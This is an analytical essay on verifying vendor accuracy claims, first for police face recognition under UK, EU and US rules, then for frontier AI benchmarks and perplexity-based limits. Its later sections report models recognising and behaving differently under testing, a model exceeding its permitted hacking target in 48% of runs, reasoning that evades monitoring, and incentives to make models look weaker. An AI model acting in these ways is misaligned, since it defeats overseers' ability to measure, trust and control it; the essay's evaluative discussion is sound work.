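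Repeated passes by one person are not independent, since software that can't match a volunteer's poor watchlist photo will probably fail on every walk. Statisticians correct for this with

effective passes = total passes / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of passes per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, which is only a guess, 50 volunteers walking ten times each are worth about 135 independent passes, and 250 volunteers walking twice are worth about 385. It is better to recruit more people than to ask the same people to walk more often.

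### What British law requires

In Britain, police forces must check software for bias even if the contract doesn't mention it. In a 2020 case brought by Ed Bridges over South Wales Police's live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the force had never properly checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons the judges found understandable, but they held that this did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. A British buyer should therefore secure the right to test the software, or access to independent results, before signing.

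Police have since described the duty in weaker terms. Kent Police plans to use the same software as Essex. Its impact assessment, which Jennings oversees, states that there is "no nationally agreed standard" for live facial recognition and concludes that each force must make "reasonable endeavours" to obtain details of independent testing and to make sure that the software is as accurate and unbiased as possible. Obtaining details is easier than checking them, and the figures Essex obtained from Corsight turned out to describe an old algorithm at a setting the force would never use.

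Kent's assessment shows how such errors spread. A version dated June 2026 still gives the total number of false alerts in Essex as one, although Essex Police had recorded three more in August 2025. It repeats Corsight's claim that its algorithm had the lowest bias of any tested, and it lists the National Physical Laboratory's work as ongoing. It also explains that each threshold applies only to its own software, yet relies on the laboratory's finding that NEC's algorithm gave fair results at a threshold of 0.6.

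The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) advises all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the design of the technology, the training data or the make-up of the watchlist. Vendors do not control who is on the watchlist, so forces would have to do some of the testing themselves even with a perfect contract.

The government plans to replace the present mixture of rules with a law covering police and other public bodies, and to create an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November. Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the body could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition in extreme cases, and that a code of practice will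 follow. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government intends to put the changes in its Police Reform Bill, and has said that systems should rest on sound science and be properly evaluated and continually reviewed.

The announcement requires rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race but sets no minimum for accuracy, so a system that missed half of every group could pass. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether each technology works, how national standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough resources (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). Until Parliament and the new body settle those questions, a force can set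 a minimum only in its contract.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead makes vendors declare their figures. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to state that level and the metrics behind it. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also give the accuracy a user can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, the results for particular groups. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, urges vendors to avoid "misleading statements" in this information (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*).

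The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says it is inherently difficult to derive useful general criteria for such varied systems. That is a good reason to leave the number to buyers, who know what they need the system to do. The declaration would still help them, because they could copy the declared figure and its conditions into the contract and test the system against them.

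The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation signed in July and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include searching for people by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The list does not include 1:1 checks that only confirm a claimed identity, gunshot detectors or weapon scanners.

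A vendor that sells one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The EU's large shared databases, including the Entry/Exit System at its borders, have until 31 December 2030 to comply (EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). This may lead vendors to put off major improvements, since a significant change would make the duties apply sooner, and outdated software is one reason field results fall short of vendors' claims.

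The Act's rules on testing in real conditions have applied since August 2026, but they permit such tests without requiring them. Under *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a vendor can try a high-risk system in its real setting before putting it on the market, alone or with a future customer. A national authority has to approve the plan, and in most countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval. Tests can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Vendors register police and border tests in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The article gives buyers no right to demand a test or see the results, so a buyer's contract still needs to provide for both.

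### American rules

The United States has no equivalent law, but in April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The first requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The second directs agencies to write contract terms that let them keep evaluating a system's performance. Neither memorandum sets an accuracy level or binds the city police departments and school districts that bought many of the systems described in earlier sections.

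Those local buyers have indirect help from the FTC, which brought the Evolv case. In December 2024 it also acted against IntelliVision, a California company that sold face recognition for home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim and had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images, instead of the millions of people it advertised. IntelliVision's algorithm also ranked outside the top 100 in NIST's accuracy tests, according to *Face Value*, a summary by the law firm FKKS.

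The final order, which the commission approved 5–0, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them, according to the FTC. The order lasts 20 years (Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*), and each breach can cost up to $51,744.

The case is a useful warning to vendors, but it does little for a buyer with a disappointing system. It came after the sales, and the settlement binds only one company. A good laboratory result could also count as reliable testing, so a vendor could comply with such an order and still quote its accuracy on mugshots to a police force that needs to search doorbell footage. But a buyer can use the commission's wording and require every bidder to attach the test behind each figure in its bid.

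### What testing costs

Testing takes months, and software can change in the meantime, as Corsight's did after both Essex evaluations. If every update needed a full field trial, police forces would stop either updating or testing. Replaying stored footage through the new version is enough for most updates, and a force can limit new trials with volunteers to camera changes and the annual check.

The price is harder to judge because forces rarely publish it. With five passes each and a guessed ρ of 0.3, a trial equivalent to 500 independent passes needs about 220 volunteers, slightly more than the 188 actors in the Cambridge study. At an assumed £150 a day, they would cost £33,000 before staff and analysis, which is a lot for a small force to spend every year on one system. If all 43 regional forces in England and Wales each ran one, the volunteers would cost about £1.4 million, compared with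 the £11 million the government has invested in tripling the number of live facial recognition vans.

Borrowing another force's results, as Kent has done, is much cheaper and partly justified, since the algorithm is the same. A national test is also better than any single force at measuring rare false alerts, because it can use very long watchlists, and at comparing groups, because it can recruit enough people. Detecting differences between six groups can take thousands of passes by each group.

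But a shared test can't measure how well one force's cameras find people, which is where the two Essex evaluations differed most. It would probably be most economical for a national laboratory to test each version of the software for false alerts and bias, and for each force to measure only the TPIR on its own streets. A travelling team could bring the volunteers and the method, so small forces would not need their own experts. The Home Office's planned oversight body could run this team, but only if it gets the resources Webster asked about.

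## What does this record teach about frontier model claims?

Governments now also buy frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later the General Services Administration arranged for federal agencies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 per agency. At that price, an agency's main concerns are staff time and the model's mistakes, so it needs to know how well the model will do the intended work. Most of the performance figures it can find come from the companies selling the models.

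### How developers report what a model can do

A benchmark is a technology test because it scores every model on the same fixed set of tasks by the same rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, usually with a system card, which describes the model's safety tests. Outside groups also test models. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models work on their own, and Epoch AI, a research group, runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath.

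*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists about 40 scores. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own tables show Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on some tests, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (65.7 against 61.2). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results in which its model trailed. With about 40 tests to choose from, though, nearly every developer can lead on at least one, as face recognition vendors can in NIST's tables.

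Each score is the highest the model reached at any effort setting, which controls how long it works on a problem. A customer has to pick one setting, and there may be none that achieves all the scores. Buyers of the Essex software faced the same problem with thresholds. OpenAI also warns that its research set-up may give slightly different results from ChatGPT. The GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the version in the tables, although both have the same name.

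Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the current version of the benchmark has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, and the main scores use only the private ones. Astra therefore solved 40 of 41 problems. With so few problems, its true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, in the first version, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems the company could see and 55% of those Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, but if access had inflated the model's score, it would have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch could check for this only because it had held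 back some problems, and buyers can do the same.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, one of them a fault in its own grading software, and corrected earlier scores. The test has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

Outside evaluators depend on what developers let them see and publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to state which findings depended on redacted material, so readers can tell where evidence is missing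 but still have to trust METR's judgement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

### Test scores beside work done

Astra's results vary enormously with the kind of test.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
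| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answer very hard maths problems with known solutions | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench | Complete professional tasks | 41.4% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Turn flaws from the previous three months into working attacks | 39.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects | about 21% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Settle unsolved maths problems for $300 each | 3% |

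The Remote Labor Index figure comes from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model at high effort and about 21% for Astra. The 97.6% figure is Astra's, so comparing it with the 41.3% compares two different models. The gap for Astra alone is wider, at 97.6% against about 21%.

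Both of Astra's scores can be right because a maths problem has one answer to check, while a freelance project has many parts, and one bad part can spoil the whole project. Suppose a project has 20 independent parts. A model that gets each part right 92.5% of the time completes 21% of projects, and one that gets each part right 95.7% of the time completes 41%. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the number of finished projects.

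Another reason the two ExploitBench results differ is the age of the flaws tested. The original test used older flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to them might have affected the scores, so it built a new test from recent ones. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, and the new test may have used a stricter standard, since OpenAI describes its result as a rate of arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any program on the target). A customer who had seen only the older test would have thought the two models fairly close, but Astra succeeded about seven times as often on the recent flaws.

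OpenAI has also measured its agents on its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

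These figures are much closer to field performance than a benchmark score because the tasks were real. But staff chose which tasks to hand over, and if researchers give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them, the success rate understates the improvement. OpenAI also estimated the human hours. An agent that needed help may still have saved someone time.

OpenAI's earlier figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation is weaker evidence. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the figure measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours of failed work count the same as eight hours of successful work.

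METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities among its aims. In an August 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of tasks, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy formatting. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of a larger set of AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely quoted coding benchmark.

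The models in both studies are now old, and the agents could not revise their work after comments, as human contributors normally can. The comparison still shows that automated tests check whether code works but not how easy it will be to maintain, which maintainers also have to consider.

According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of work by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release now involves about twice as much of it as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, but much of it may be waiting for people to review it or may never have been needed. OpenAI's November report lists lines of code changed among its measures of research output, but this study is a good reason to treat that as a measure of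 activity.

### Which lessons carry over

A buyer of a frontier model needs to know the conditions behind a score, including the exact version, effort setting, tools, budget and number of attempts, as much as a buyer of face recognition needs to know the threshold. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful only to a buyer who can tell which attempt is right.

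Government offices may also not get the same results as vendors if they have smaller budgets. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent costs, which few government offices would approve.

OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards it puts on the public version of Astra, which refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks. That was the right choice for measuring how dangerous the model could be, but a security team that buys the public version can't expect the 100% score.

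Developers often announce successes without saying how many attempts failed. The mathematician Terence Tao criticized AI results in mathematics for this in a 2026 lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom build on his criticism in *FrontierMath Erdős*, calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complained that developers often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and whether part of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems, with $300 to spend on each and no human guidance. Astra solved two and the others none.

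A later OpenAI release shows how much a success rate depends on which problems are counted. In October 2026 the company published results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this perhaps the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them. It described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The 63%, 6% and 45% figures can all be correct, but a research agency deciding what to pay for would want a rate calculated on problems like its own. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't easily repeat the rest.

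The same release shows why a buyer should separate misses from false alarms. A model that fails at a task can either report the failure or present wrong work as correct. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three of the 372 results and repaired 14 others within four days. Fewer than 1% of the published claims had failed by then, but the model had produced nothing publishable on about 91% of the problems. Live facial recognition with a high threshold shows the same pattern of few false alarms and many misses.

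For an office, an agent that hands in bad work is usually worse than one that reports failure. Suppose an agent completes 46 out of 100 tasks correctly. If it reports failure on 44 of the others and hands in bad work on ten, then 46 of the 56 finished pieces are good, or 82%. If it never reports failure, only 46% are good and staff have to check everything. The success rate is 46% in both cases. OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, on which Astra's rate was 4.2% against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, measures part of this problem, but its test questions may be very different from an agency's files.

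Testing on the buyer's own tasks matters even more for these models because their success rates vary so much by task. At OpenAI's highest and lowest rates, the agents would complete about 68% of tasks for a team whose work was 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, but 36% for a team with the opposite mix. An agency can build a test from a few hundred past cases with known answers, such as benefit letters that senior staff have already checked. It should keep these cases away from the supplier and off the internet, where they could end up in a later model's training data.

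Once the model is in use, somebody has to record whether its work was right. ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy figure counted everything as correct unless a customer complained. A department that judged a drafting assistant by complaints would repeat the error, because clerks won't report a wrong date they don't notice. Checking a random sample of outputs each month, including those nobody questioned, gives a much better figure at a modest cost.

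A tester can also use the sample to check whether an update has made the model worse, although small changes take many tasks to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% at the usual level of statistical significance, the tester needs about 680 tasks for each version if each gets different tasks. If both versions run the same tasks, and the update breaks 8% of them and fixes 3%, about 340 tasks are enough. Suppliers often host these models and can update them centrally, so the contract should require them to announce each change and keep the old version available during the retest.

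### Where the comparison fails

A tester can describe a gunshot detector's performance with two or three error rates because it does one job, but people use a frontier model for many different tasks. A department might test it for summarising reports, then find staff using it to check eligibility for a benefit. No contract can list an error rate for every use, and an average such as Astra's 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index hides important differences between uses. The practical answer is to approve uses one at a time, test each use that could do serious harm, and accept that informal uses will go unmeasured.

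A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, one through its web app and one through Epoch's own set-up. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, but only four were solved both times. NIST can rerun a face-matching algorithm and get identical scores, but a buyer has to test a language model several times to learn how far to rely on any single answer.

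Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better when their instructions and surroundings suggest a test. The Essex software, by contrast, processed laboratory footage exactly as it would process a crowd in Southend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects future models to become more aware of evaluation and training, and today's main methods of auditing their behaviour to work less well.

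This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. In one OpenAI evaluation, models faced a difficult or impossible hacking task and could go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked it to evade monitoring. Researchers therefore have less evidence of why a model behaved well. It would help to plant test cases among ordinary work, as police testers send volunteers through a real crowd, provided the planted cases look like the rest.

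In the procurement cases, the worry was usually that a vendor's figure was too high, but when a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as write a working cyberattack, the worry is that the score is too low. A weak prompt, a missing tool or a small budget can make a capable model fail. Epoch AI's scores for some older OpenAI models differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems.

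The formula that turns a false match rate into an error rate for a whole search also applies to repeated attempts to attack with a model. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack on 1% of independent attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success and reporting that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

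A model that fails a task once tends to fail it again for the same reason, so repeated attempts are not independent. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 96%, so assuming independence exaggerates the benefit of repetition. Still, 13 points is a large gain from trying again, and an attacker can also change the instructions between attempts. A negative result supports a safety claim only if the tester tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

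Scores also go out of date much faster than in face recognition. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro 38% and Astra 97.6%, all within about a year, although the last figure is for the revised set of problems. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, and a public tender can take that long. An agency that rejected an AI agent because of the 2025 result would have been right then, but might well be wrong by the time it signed a contract for something else. An old test is worse than no test when it is used to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because it reassures people about abilities that newer models may have gained.

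Tests also become outdated. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones as models improved. By April, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* instead criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

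### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. The model's loss is its average surprise at the tokens that actually come next, and perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity:

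loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 0.90 means a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model's uncertainty is on average like that of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone. The exceptions described above make perplexity appealing, because it doesn't depend on choosing a list of tasks and, unlike a FrontierMath score, isn't capped at 100%.

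Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives losses for four OpenAI models beside their scores on a general index of capability.

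| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. Perplexity, like a NIST score, therefore leaves much of the finished system unmeasured.

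Even for pretraining alone, directly comparing companies' loss per token would be wrong. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second is inside Pachocki's window, although neither model is better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove most of the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard.

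Even after that adjustment, lower perplexity wouldn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a January 2026 paper, proves that the two can favor different models. For example, one model might answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and always give its answer a probability of 99.9%, while another answers 80 correctly and always gives its answer 80%. The first model's loss would be 0.69, almost all of it from its ten confident mistakes, against 0.50 for the second, so the second would have the lower perplexity. Perplexity also reflects how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy, which is valuable, but a buyer who needs correct answers might prefer the first model.

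A limit would also reverse the usual incentive, because a developer close to it would want its model to look weaker, whereas a vendor of weapon scanners wants a high score. Kaplan argues that developers could shift the score by changing how they train the model or format the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a company could raise perplexity with almost no loss of the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. That is a strong objection to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed including other measurements.

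Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but the tests for them can again become outdated or be recognised by the model. Using perplexity alongside them seems sensible, since a sudden fall in loss could prompt evaluators to test again even if benchmark scores have not changed.

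Outsiders can now compare only the trend in each company's loss, because each company measures it with its own code. OpenAI also acknowledges using a small amount of held-out text (text kept out of training). An independent laboratory could fix both problems by scoring every company's model, per character, on one large secret collection of recent text, much as NIST does with its secret photographs. It would need access to each model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, a version that customers seldom see.
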